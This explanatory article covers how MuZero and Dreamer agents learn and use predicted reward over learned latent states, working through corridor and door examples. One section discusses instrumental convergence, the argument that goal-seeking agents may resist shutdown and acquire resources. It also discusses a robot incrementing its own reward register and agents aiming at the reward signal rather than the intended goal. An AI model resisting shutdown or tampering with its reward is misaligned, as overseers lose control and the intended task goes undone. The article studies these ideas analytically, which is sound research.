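# Rewards predicted over learned latent states: what agents such as MuZero and Dreamer value

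## Reward, models and learned states

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total of numerical reward. Some agents also learn a model of their surroundings, a network that predicts what will follow from an action, so that they can test behaviour in prediction before acting. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, searches through such predictions before each move. Dreamer, a line of agents that learn control from camera images, uses them to train its policy, the network that chooses its actions. Both learn to compute vectors of numbers, called latent states, and make their predictions about these vectors. A network attached to the vectors predicts reward, which the agents use to compare imagined futures. Such an agent might value features of the world, errors of its own model,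 or reward itself, and it is not obvious which.

### States, actions and discounted reward

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. "Markov" means that the present state is assumed to contain everything from the past that is relevant to the future. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

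Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a toy example with five cells in a row. We can picture this as a small robot in a corridor, with a stairwell at the left end, a charging dock at the right end, and cells 1, 2 and 3 between them. The robot can step left or right. Entering the dock gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Falling down the stairs also ends the episode, but neither that nor any other step gives a reward.

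The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of its rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. From cell 1 the robot needs three steps to reach the dock, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its return is $0 + 0 + 0.9^2 = 0.81$. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the process ends at the next step. On that reading, Murphy calculates that an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ that acts ten times a second looks about two seconds ahead.

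The value function gives the return to expect from a state under a policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s, \pi\right]$$

To choose between actions an agent needs a number for each of them, and for this the field uses the action-value function, $Q$. For the best possible policy it satisfies a recursive equation due to Richard Bellman, in which the worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action afterwards:

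$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

In the corridor the numbers come out as follows.

| Cell and step | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left (stairs) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, right | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 2, left | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2, right | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3, left | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 3, right (dock) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $\gamma = 0$, the robot in cell 1 has no reason to avoid the stairs, because both steps have a value of 0. With $\gamma = 1$, it avoids the stairs but has no reason to hurry. In cell 2, a step away from the dock is worth as much as a step towards it, because the robot can always turn round. With the $\gamma$ in the middle column, it goes straight to the dock. The designer picks both $\gamma$ and the reward function, and the choice of $\gamma$ changes what the robot does.

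### Seeing only part of the world

So far the robot has known which cell it is in. Real agents mostly get an observation, such as a camera image, that shows only part of the situation. This is called partial observability, and it makes the decision problem a partially observable Markov decision process.

Suppose the dock and the stairwell swap ends on some days. The robot starts in cell 2, where an arrow on the wall points to the dock, and cells 1 and 3 have identical blank walls. A fixed rule that reads only the current image must choose the same action in both blank cells. If that action is to step right, the robot reaches the dock on days when it is on the right. On the other days, the robot follows the arrow left into cell 1, steps right, sees the arrow again, and moves back and forth forever. Flipping a coin in the blank cells would eventually get it to the dock, with some wasted steps.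 To go straight there every time, the robot must remember the arrow, so its policy has to depend on the history $h_t$, the whole record of observations and actions so far.

In principle, an ideal summary of that record is the belief state, $b_t = p(w_t \mid h_t)$, which gives the probability of each possible state of the world $w_t$ given the history $h_t$. The agent needs nothing more to choose its actions. If the camera misreads the arrow one time in five and both layouts are equally common, one look leaves the robot 80% confident of the dock's direction, and a second, independent look that agrees raises this to about 94%. The calculation is easy for a corridor, but Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable" for anything large, and it also requires knowing the true rules of the world beforehand.

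Practitioners therefore use approximations. The simplest is to give the policy the last few images at once, which fails whenever the clue is older than those images. A stronger method trains a recurrent neural network, which updates a vector of numbers each time a new observation arrives. That vector is a latent state, and the learned function that computes it from the history is the encoder. Unlike a belief state, the vector has no meaning fixed in advance. Training alone determines what it retains, and none of its entries has to stand for "dock on the left".

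### Learning with and without a model

A model-free agent learns what to do, or what its actions are worth, without learning what they lead to. Q-learning is the standard example. After each step the agent shifts its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted worth of the best next action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

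The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the shift. Suppose the robot walks repeatedly from cell 1 to the dock in the original corridor, with the dock on the right, $\eta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and every estimate starting at zero. The first trip changes only the estimate for stepping right from cell 3, which rises to 0.5. On the second trip, the estimate for cell 2 rises to about 0.23. The estimate for cell 1 doesn't change until the third trip. The reward's effect spreads back only one cell per trip, which is tolerable in a corridor but a problem when each trip wears out a real robot's motors.

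A model-based agent learns the transition rule and the reward function, then uses them to work out how to behave. After a single trip, such a robot has recorded that moving right leads from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to the dock, where it receives a reward of 1. It can then compute the value of cell 1, 0.81, without a second trip. It can also reuse the transitions when the task changes. If someone moves the reward to cell 2, for example, the learned transitions still apply. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) presents this benefit as central to the case for learning models.

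MuZero uses its model for decision-time planning, searching over imagined action sequences just before it acts. Dreamer uses its model for imagination training, in which it generates imagined experience and trains a policy on it, so that the policy can later choose actions without searching. In both methods the model may be wrong, and behaviour that looks excellent under a wrong model may be poor in the world.

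It matters a good deal what the model is a model of. The corridor robot's model was about cells, which the designer named in advance and anyone can check against the floor plan. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, had the same advantage on a larger scale: its programmers gave it the rules of chess and Go, so every position in its search was a legal position and the rules settled who had won. A robot with a camera has no such list of states. It could try to predict the next image pixel by pixel, but most pixels have no bearing on the task. Many recent agents therefore predict latent states instead, using three learned functions:

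$$z_t = e(h_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = g(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat r_t = \rho(z_t, a_t)$$

The encoder $e$ turns the history into a latent state $z_t$. The dynamics function $g$ takes that state and an action, and outputs the next latent state. In many designs, $g$ outputs a probability distribution over next states, and the agent samples from it. The reward head $\rho$ predicts the reward.

To imagine a future, the agent encodes what it has seen so far, picks an action, applies the dynamics function, reads off the predicted reward, and repeats from the new latent state. Oh reserves "trajectory" for sequences from the real environment and "rollout" for these imagined ones. After the first step of a rollout, the network works from its own previous output, with no new observation to correct it.

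### From the dock to a predicted number

When the states are given, the designer can write a reward function that returns 1 for entering the dock and 0 otherwise. This is not possible with latent states, because nobody knows beforehand which vectors will correspond to the dock. The reward head has to learn that correspondence from examples, which puts several steps between what the designer wanted and what the robot does.

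At one end is the rewarded feature, the state of affairs in the world that the designer had in mind: the robot is in the dock. A pressure plate in the dock detects the robot and transmits a 1, and this received number is the reward signal. During training the reward head learns to output something near 1 for the latent states in which the signal arrived. Finally the agent compares imagined futures, $n$ steps long, by a score of roughly this form:

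$$\hat G = \hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} \hat r_{n-1} + \gamma^n \hat v(z_n)$$

The last term, $\hat v(z_n)$, is the value estimate, a network's prediction of all the reward still to come after the rollout stops. Every term is the output of a network. The pressure plate affects the comparison only through its past influence on those networks, and the dock is one causal step further back.

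While the robot trains in its corridor, the plate transmits a 1 exactly when the robot is in the dock, and the reward head outputs a number near 1 at the same times. Watching the robot succeed therefore can't show whether its choices aim at being in the dock, the plate's signal or the reward head's output. But these don't always occur together. If someone leaves a heavy box on the plate, the signal arrives with no robot in the dock. If someone hangs a photograph of the dock in cell 1, the encoder produces nearly the same vector for the photograph as for the dock. What the robot goes for in such cases is evidence about its object of value, meaning what its choices aim at when things that occurred together in training no longer do.

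The textbook formalism does not settle the matter, and it is inconsistent about where reward comes from. In Murphy's general picture of an agent, the agent computes reward by comparing its internal state with an internal goal, whereas in the Markov decision process a few pages later, the environment sends the reward. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a received number. This is a claim about how one might express a goal, so a designer can accept it and still not know what a particular trained network will pursue once the box is on the plate.

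### Survival, resources and what a goal is about

One reason the answer matters is the argument that many different goals lead to the same behaviour. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone takes care to prevent it. Even a robot that cares only about chess has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave this idea its usual form and named it the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things, including survival, resources and keeping one's goals intact, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power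 by default?*, suggests that most of these things are forms of power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's "and so" links a claim about what would be useful to a claim about what agents will do. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank, and an agent with several goals may likewise decline something useful because it conflicts too much with its other goals.

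The corridor illustrates the argument on a small scale. Suppose that entering one of the five places gives a reward of 1 and nothing else gives any reward. A robot that starts in cell 1 with $\gamma = 0.9$ does best to keep off the stairs in four of the five possible cases. The exception is when the reward is at the bottom of the stairs. With $\gamma = 0$ the pattern mostly disappears, which fits Bostrom's condition that the final goal must extend some way into the future.

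That count depends on the goals being about places in the corridor. If they are about other things, the argument may weaken or change. Some sensible goals concern histories. One frame of the video game Minecraft seldom shows whether a player has sheared a sheep to get wool, so the MineDojo researchers, in an example that Murphy describes, trained a network to score the last several frames against a sentence stating the goal. But if a goal can be any ranking of complete histories, we can't predict anything about an agent's survival from the fact that it maximises something. Grace (2021) recounts the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's point that even a creature that just twitches on the ground is maximising a utility function that gives the highest score to exactly those twitches. One needs a reason to think the agent ranks outcomes, and formal results on power-seeking depend heavily on what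 kind of ranking one assumes.

A goal can also be about the agent's own internals. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, describes a hypothetical chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function increases with the register's value, the robot can increment the register instead of playing chess. Omohundro proposed stating the utility function in terms of what should happen in the world. This is sound advice for a hand-written utility function, but it is harder to follow when the agent ranks futures by the output of a reward head, because the designer never writes down what that output is about.

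An agent's plans also depend on what its model can represent. An ordinary chess engine searches over board positions, none of which represents someone shutting the engine off, so its search cannot find a move that prevents this. A learned latent state may or may not represent a shutdown, depending on what the agent has observed and what information training led the encoder to keep.

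## How MuZero and Dreamer learn and use predicted reward

MuZero and the Dreamer agents use predicted reward at different times and learn their latent states from different signals. These choices determine how much a wrong prediction can affect behaviour before real experience corrects it.

### MuZero's three functions

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which consists of three connected networks. The representation function is the encoder, which reads the last 8 board positions in Go, the last 100 in chess, and in Atari the last 32 screen images with the 32 actions that led to them. The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state, so MuZero's reward head is part of its dynamics function. The prediction function takes a latent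 state and outputs a probability for each action and a value estimate.

$$z^0 = e(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad \hat r^k, z^k = g(z^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, \hat v^k = f(z^k)$$

The superscript counts imagined steps.

AlphaZero searched with the rules of the game, but MuZero gets a list of legal moves only for the current position on the board. Deeper in its search it may consider illegal moves, though the network soon learns to give them little probability because they never occur in the training games. The search can also continue past checkmate, so Schrittwieser and colleagues train the network to predict the same value from there on.

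### What MuZero's training checks

The training program draws a stretch of past play from a store called the replay buffer. It encodes the first moment and then unrolls the dynamics function for $K = 5$ steps, feeding in the actions that the agent really took. At each step it compares three predictions with the record:

$$\ell_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^r(r_{t+k}, \hat r_t^k) + \ell^v(y_{t+k}, \hat v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k)\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

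The last term keeps the network's weights, $\theta$, small. The reward term compares the predicted reward with the reward signal that arrived. The policy term compares the network's action probabilities with the share of simulations that the search gave to each action at that moment, so the network learns to imitate the search. The value term needs a target for all future reward, and in Atari this is

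$$y_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{9} r_{t+10} + \gamma^{10}\nu_{t+10}$$

where $\nu_{t+10}$ is the value that the search computed ten steps later. With MuZero's discount factor of 0.997, $\gamma^{10}$ is about 0.97. Ten real rewards anchor the target, and an estimate that depends partly on predicted rewards supplies nearly everything after them.

Board games are simpler because the only reward is the final result, −1, 0 or 1, which is also the value target. Schrittwieser and colleagues omit the reward term for these games, so the search in Go or chess uses value estimates but not the reward head. Claims about what MuZero does with predicted reward therefore apply only to Atari.

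Even in Atari, the predicted reward is not quite the average reward. The network outputs probabilities over the 601 whole numbers from −300 to 300, on a compressed scale where large rewards lie closer together. A compressed target of 3.7 becomes a weight of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. To get a prediction, the program averages on the compressed scale and then undoes the compression. Suppose a step gives 100 points half the time and nothing otherwise, and the latent state doesn't reveal which. A perfectly trained network would then predict about 30, although the true average is 50. The compression, which was chosen to make training stable, therefore makes the agent somewhat averse to gambles.

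No term in MuZero's loss compares a latent state with the screen, the board or the latent state encoded from the next real observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the internal state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". The latent state is trained only to help predict reward, value and policy, so it may or may not include a recognisable picture of the game.

The unroll helps the reward head by training it on latent states that the dynamics function produced, up to five steps deep, which are the kind of state it receives during a search. But the search can go deeper than five steps, and the head then predicts rewards from states at depths that training didn't cover.

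New games also correct the reward predictions. The agent keeps playing with the latest version of the network, which is updated every 1,000 training steps, and adds these games to the replay buffer. If a mistaken prediction leads to a worthless state, the buffer records the low reward the agent actually received, and later training lowers the prediction. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze repeats the search on old games with the latest network. This changes the policy and value targets but not the recorded rewards.

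### A two-step search

Before each move, MuZero grows a tree of imagined futures. Schrittwieser and colleagues allow 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation starts from the latent state of the present situation and, at every node, follows the action with the highest score:

$$\bar Q(z,a) + C\,P(z,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

$\bar Q$ is the average return that earlier simulations found through that action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $P$ is the probability that the prediction function assigns to the action, $N$ counts visits, and $C$ stays close to 1.25 in searches of this size. The second term is larger for actions with a high probability and few visits, which steers simulations towards them. When a simulation reaches an action with no node behind it, the program calls the dynamics function once, adds the new node, and passes the predicted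 rewards and the node's value estimate back up the path. After the last simulation, the agent samples an action, and actions with more visits are more likely to be picked.

Suppose an agent can go left or right, looks two steps ahead and does not discount.

| First action | Predicted reward, step 1 | Predicted reward, step 2 | Value estimate at the leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
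| Right | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The agent goes left because left totals 1.5 and right totals 1.3. If one of the three numbers for right is too high by 0.3, right totals 1.6 and the agent goes right instead. An overestimate of more than 0.2 in any of the three would have been enough. The total would also be 1.6 if the extra 0.3 were real.

A full search is a little less sensitive to the error, because $\bar Q$ is an average. Suppose right has two continuations, one worth 1.2 and another whose value the error has raised to 1.6. After one visit to each, right averages 1.4 and still loses. But further search makes this particular mistake worse, because simulations tend to return to continuations that look good. After four visits to the inflated continuation and one to the other, right averages 1.52.

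Searching again after each step gives the agent some protection against prediction errors. If the error is in the leaf value, the agent steps right, receives a real observation, encodes it and searches again, which may remove the error. But if the error is in the first predicted reward, the agent has already acted on it by the time the real reward arrives.

With this method, MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. In Atari it beat R2D2, the strongest earlier agent, in 42 of 57 games. Its play comes partly from searching before each action and partly from a policy that has learned to imitate that search, and the balance varies between games.

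### DreamerV3's world model

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer. *Nature* published a revised account, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, in April 2025. DreamerV3 has a world model, a policy network called the actor, and a value network called the critic.

The world model is a recurrent state-space model. Its latent state has two parts, $z_t = (m_t, y_t)$. The memory $m_t$ is a vector that a recurrent network updates at every step. The code $y_t$ is a set of choices among discrete categories, which the agent draws at random from probabilities that a network outputs. With $x_t$ for the current image, the model works as follows:

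$$\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & m_t = f(m_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{code, with the image:}\quad & y_t \sim q(y_t \mid m_t, x_t)\\
\text{code, without it:}\quad & \hat y_t \sim p(\hat y_t \mid m_t)\\
\text{reward head:}\quad & \hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid m_t, y_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Two other heads take the same latent state as input. The continuation head predicts whether the episode will continue, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the image.

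The agent computes its code from the memory and the current image. When it imagines future steps, it has no image, so it predicts the code from the memory alone. One loss trains this prediction to match the code computed with the image, and another, with a tenth of the weight, makes the codes easier to predict. The remaining loss trains the model to predict the image, the reward and the continuation signal.

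DreamerV3's latent state, unlike MuZero's, has to support a reconstruction of the whole image. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of DreamerV3 on 14 tasks, blocking either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) tests a version without a decoder, in which the model learns by predicting a continuous representation of the next input. Dreamer agents can thus predict reward from quite different kinds of latent state.

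DreamerV3's reward head also outputs probabilities over a set of possible rewards, spaced more widely at larger values, but it averages them on the original scale. For the gamble between 100 and nothing, a perfectly trained head would predict 50, while MuZero's would predict about 30. The head's output weights start at zero, so it predicts zero reward at the start of training.

The reward head learns from latent states whose code came from a real image, but during imagination it receives states whose code the model guessed. Training the guess is supposed to keep the two codes alike. *Perception into Imagination* (November 2026), a variant of Dreamer for navigation, also addresses the mismatch directly. Starting from remembered moments, it rolls the model forward along the recorded actions without showing it further images, and trains the reward head to predict the recorded rewards from those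 imagined states. This correction changes only the reward head. MuZero's five-step unroll has done something similar from the start.

### Learning from imagined returns

For imagination training, DreamerV3 encodes a moment from its replay buffer. From there, the actor chooses actions inside the model for 15 steps, and the reward head predicts the reward at each step. The critic's value estimate accounts for reward after the last step.

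The program then has to turn these numbers into a target for each imagined state. It could rely on the critic straight after the first step, which is risky while the critic is poor, or it could add up every predicted reward to the end of the rollout, which makes the target depend on a long chain of guesses. The lambda-return blends the two. In the indexing of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, and with the predicted chance of continuing, $\hat c_t$, written out, it is

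$$\hat R_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\,\hat c_t\left[(1-\lambda)\,\hat v_{t+1} + \lambda\,\hat R_{t+1}\right]$$

The calculation runs backwards from the last imagined state, where the return equals the critic's value estimate. With $\lambda = 0$, the target uses one predicted reward and the critic's estimate for the next state. With $\lambda = 1$, it uses every predicted reward in the rollout. DreamerV3 sets $\lambda$ to 0.95.

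In the earlier corridor example, with the dock on the right and $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot imagines walking from cell 1 to the dock. The reward head outputs 0, 0 and 1, and the continuation head correctly predicts that the episode ends at the dock. The critic is only partly trained, so it outputs 0.5 for cell 2 and 0.6 for cell 3, while the correct values are 0.9 and 1.

| Imagined state | Calculation | Lambda-return |
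|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 | $1$ | 1 |
| Cell 2 | $0 + 0.9\,(0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 1)$ | 0.882 |
| Cell 1 | $0 + 0.9\,(0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.882)$ | 0.777 |

The correct value for cell 1 is 0.81, so the result is close. With $\lambda = 0$, the result would have been 0.45. All three cells get a useful target from a single imagined trip, whereas the Q-learning robot needed three real trips to change its estimate for cell 1.

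The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor learns from the difference between the return and the critic's estimate. If the critic's output for cell 1 is 0.4, the imagined trip's return is 0.377 higher, and training makes the actor more likely to step right from cell 1. The actor's loss also includes a small bonus for randomness, to keep it trying different actions. Before the update, the program divides the difference by the spread of recent returns if that spread exceeds 1, so that one setting works for games with very different scores.

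A wrong prediction enters the same calculation. Suppose the reward head predicts 0.9 for falling down the stairs, when the real reward is 0. The imagined return for stepping left from cell 1 is then 0.9, more than the 0.777 for stepping right, so the actor learns to prefer the stairs even though the robot has never fallen. In DreamerV3, the real robot keeps exploring during this training. When it does fall, a reward of 0 enters the replay buffer, training lowers the prediction, and later imagined trips favour the dock again. Oh describes this as a closed loop between real experience and imagination.

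### Real rewards in the critic's training

Hafner and colleagues also trained DreamerV3's critic on real experience, for environments where reward is hard to predict. The program computes lambda-returns along stretches of experience from the replay buffer, using the rewards the agent actually received. For the value estimates in the formula, it uses the returns computed from imagined trajectories that start at the same states. The loss on the real stretches has a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for the imagined ones.

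Suppose an inflated predicted reward raises the imagined return for some state to 1.3, while replayed experience gives 1.0. If the state appears equally often in both kinds of training, the critic's estimate settles near $(1.3 + 0.3 \times 1.0)/1.3 \approx 1.23$, so the real rewards lower it by only about 0.07.

The actor has no such second source, so real rewards affect it only through the networks trained on them. The returns in its loss include the reward head's predictions. A more accurate critic improves the value estimate at the end of the rollout and provides a better baseline, but it doesn't correct errors in the rewards predicted for the 15 steps in between.

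When the agent acts in the real environment, it updates its memory, encodes the new image and samples an action from the actor "without lookahead". It doesn't call the reward head or the critic, so predicted reward affects the choice only through what the actor's weights already contain.

### DreamerV3 in Minecraft

DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a designed series of lessons. According to the project page by Hafner and colleagues, the first diamond came after 30 million steps, or 17 days of playing time, and all ten training runs found at least one within 100 million steps. By the end of training, though, only 0.4% of episodes produced a diamond.

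In that experiment, the environment gave 1 point for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, counting each item once per episode. A single screen image doesn't show which items have already counted, so Hafner and colleagues gave the agent a list of the highest number of each item it had held so far. The environment also subtracted 0.01 points for each heart of health lost and added 0.01 for each heart regained, and the episode ended if the player died. If the agent avoids danger, the reward signal itself therefore explains some of that caution, and the agent need not have discovered that staying alive is useful.

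### Dreamer 4 and a fixed set of recordings

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained their agent, Dreamer 4, to play Minecraft without letting it play the real game until the final test. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid human players, which included their mouse and keyboard actions. The motivation is robotics, where a half-trained agent could break things.

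Training has three phases. The first trains two networks. One learns to compress video frames into latent states and to reconstruct the frames from them. The other is a large transformer, a network that relates the items in a sequence to one another, and it learns to predict the next latent states from past states and actions.

In the second phase, Hafner and colleagues add a policy head, which learns to copy the human players, and a reward head. Both heads take one of 20 tasks as input, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe, and predict several steps ahead. The researchers derived the rewards from game events in the recordings, giving a reward at the moment a task succeeds and none otherwise. The reward head's predictions for the same scene therefore depend on the task it is given.

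The researchers also took two precautions against overly optimistic predictions. First, although half of the second-phase data consists of clips in which a player completes a task, the transformer learns to predict the future only from the other, unselected half, because learning from the successful clips would make it predict success too often. Second, information flows from the video into the parts of the transformer that serve the policy and the reward head, but not back, so a stated task cannot by itself change the predicted future. The reward loss can still adjust the transformer's weights, though. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), which reproduces Dreamer 4, deliberately includes a variant in which the reward loss also trains the dynamics.

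Imagination training is the third phase. The transformer is now frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change. Each rollout starts from a recorded moment, the policy head chooses actions, the transformer predicts what follows, and the reward head scores it. A new value head learns lambda-returns, as in DreamerV3. The policy's loss is different:

$$\mathcal L = \frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln \pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\right]$$

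$D^+$ contains the imagined states where the return was at least as high as the value estimate, and $D^-$ contains those where it was lower. Training makes the actions taken in $D^+$ more likely and those taken in $D^-$ less likely, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the two sets equal weight. Only the sign of the difference between return and estimate matters, so an action that beats the estimate by 5 is reinforced as much as one that beats it by 0.01. A huge error in predicted reward therefore does no more damage at that step than a small one that also flips the sign.

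The last term penalises the policy for moving away from the behavioural prior, a frozen copy of the policy from the end of the second phase. The penalty is $\beta$ times the divergence between the new action probabilities and those of the copy. If the policy puts all its probability on an action to which the prior gave a probability of one half, the divergence is $\ln 2$, about 0.7. For an action to which the prior gave 1%, it is $\ln 100$, about 4.6. With $\beta = 0.3$, the penalties are about 0.2 and 1.4. The policy can depart from what human players do, but the penalty is largest for actions they hardly ever take, which are also the actions for which the recordings give the model least evidence.

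Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes of the real game.

| Item obtained | Before imagination training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Only seven of a thousand attempts produced a diamond, but the results for iron items rest on hundreds of successes. Those results are decent evidence that predicted reward tracked real success closely enough to be useful. If the reward head had mostly rewarded false successes, training against it should have made real results worse. The agent also became faster in successful episodes, obtaining an iron pickaxe after 13.3 minutes on average instead of 17.0. On the project page, Hafner and colleagues make the stronger claim that the reward model accurately identifies success in imagined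 scenes, but they give no error rate. Items in the world model's imagined inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time, which matters because many of the tasks involve obtaining items.

The diamond rates of DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 can't be compared directly. DreamerV3 played half-hour episodes, saw exact inventory counts and had simplified crafting commands. Dreamer 4 saw only the screen and acted through a mouse and keyboard. It also followed a fixed list of subgoals, from ten logs to diamonds, that the researchers had written and ordered.

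During imagination training, no real outcome could correct Dreamer 4's reward head. If the head had overestimated the reward for an unusual imagined scene, the policy would have practised reaching that scene, and the fixed recordings might have contained no evidence of the mistake. The behavioural prior limits how much such errors affect the policy, but it does not correct the reward predictions. Hafner and colleagues suggest using small amounts of corrective data from real play in future work.

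### Planning at each decision, or practice beforehand

Suppose that after training, an engineer swaps the corridor robot's reward head for one that outputs 1 for the stairs and 0 for the dock. A robot that plans as MuZero does in Atari would change its behaviour at the next decision. From cell 1, a step left to the stairs now scores 1. A step right scores at most $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, and only because the old value estimate for cell 2 still reflects the dock. Once the search tries the stairs, it therefore rates them higher. The old policy would steer simulations towards the dock for a while, which might matter if the search ran very few simulations.

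A robot that acts as DreamerV3 does would keep heading to the dock. Its actor never calls the reward head, so the swap has no effect until the actor gets more training in imagination. If the reward head predicts too much reward for the stairs, an engineer can fix a planning robot by correcting the head and the value estimates, but would also have to retrain the policy of a robot trained in imagination.

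*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies model-based learning at test time to DreamerV3 and two related agents, so the agents use predicted reward again after ordinary training has ended. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) keeps MuZero's search but replaces the single latent vector with a set of slots, each meant to represent an object.

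In robotics, *Dream to Remember* (2026) gets its imagined reward from a classifier that predicts whether a latent state satisfies the task. A rollout stops once the classifier's confidence exceeds 90%, partly so that the policy can't collect reward after the task is done. The researchers decided against training a reward model for a second world model because they judged that world model too inaccurate to optimise a policy inside it.

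Dreamer 4 was still the newest Dreamer on Hafner's website at the end of November 2026. Hafner now runs Embo (2026), a robotics company that launched publicly that month with $110 million in funding. It plans to train a single model on internet video, let the model practise motor skills in imagined scenarios and then improve it by reinforcement learning. Embo has not yet published results.

The table compares the main agents as their designers trained them.

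| Agent | What shapes the latent state | Where predicted reward enters | At decision time or only in training? | Does new experience correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, Atari | Prediction of reward, value and policy | Sums inside the search; indirectly, the value and policy targets | Both | Yes, through new games during training |
| MuZero, board games | Prediction of the final result and policy | Only as a value estimate of the result | Both, as a value estimate | Yes, through new games during training |
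| DreamerV3 | Mostly image reconstruction, with reward and continuation | Imagined returns that train actor and critic | Only in training | Yes, through new play; real rewards also train the critic |
| Dreamer 4 | Video reconstruction and prediction, then fine-tuning on actions and rewards | Imagined returns that train the policy and value heads | Only in training | No, the recordings are fixed |

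## What a learned state keeps of the world

A reward head can predict different rewards for two situations only if the encoder gives them different latent states. An agent that compares futures by predicted reward therefore cannot take into account anything the encoder drops. MuZero trains its encoder only to help predict reward, value and policy, and an exact theory describes what a model used only for such predictions may leave out.

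### A door, a wall and a two-state model

A robot stands in front of a charging dock that has a door. The door is open or closed and the wall beside it is red or blue, which makes four states. The reward is 1 for every step that starts with the door open and 0 for every other step. Once open, the door stays open, and the wall never changes colour. When the door is closed, the robot can wait, which does nothing, or push, which opens the door half the time. The robot also carries a key card it has never used.

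With $\gamma = 0.9$, an open door is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. A closed door is worth 0 if the robot always waits. If it always pushes, the worth $x$ of a closed door satisfies

$$x = 0 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 10 + 0.5\,x), \qquad \text{so } x \approx 8.2$$

The wall's colour does not affect these calculations, so a model with only two latent states, "open" and "closed", gives the same values as a model with all four states.

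Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined exactly when one model can stand in for another in this way. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which takes a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, and looks one step ahead:

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s) = \mathbb E_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

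A learned model, meaning a reward function together with a transition rule, has its own version of this operator, $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$. Take some policies, collected in a set $\Pi$, and some functions, collected in a set $\mathcal V$. For these two sets, the model is value equivalent to the environment if

$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v = \mathcal T_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal V$$

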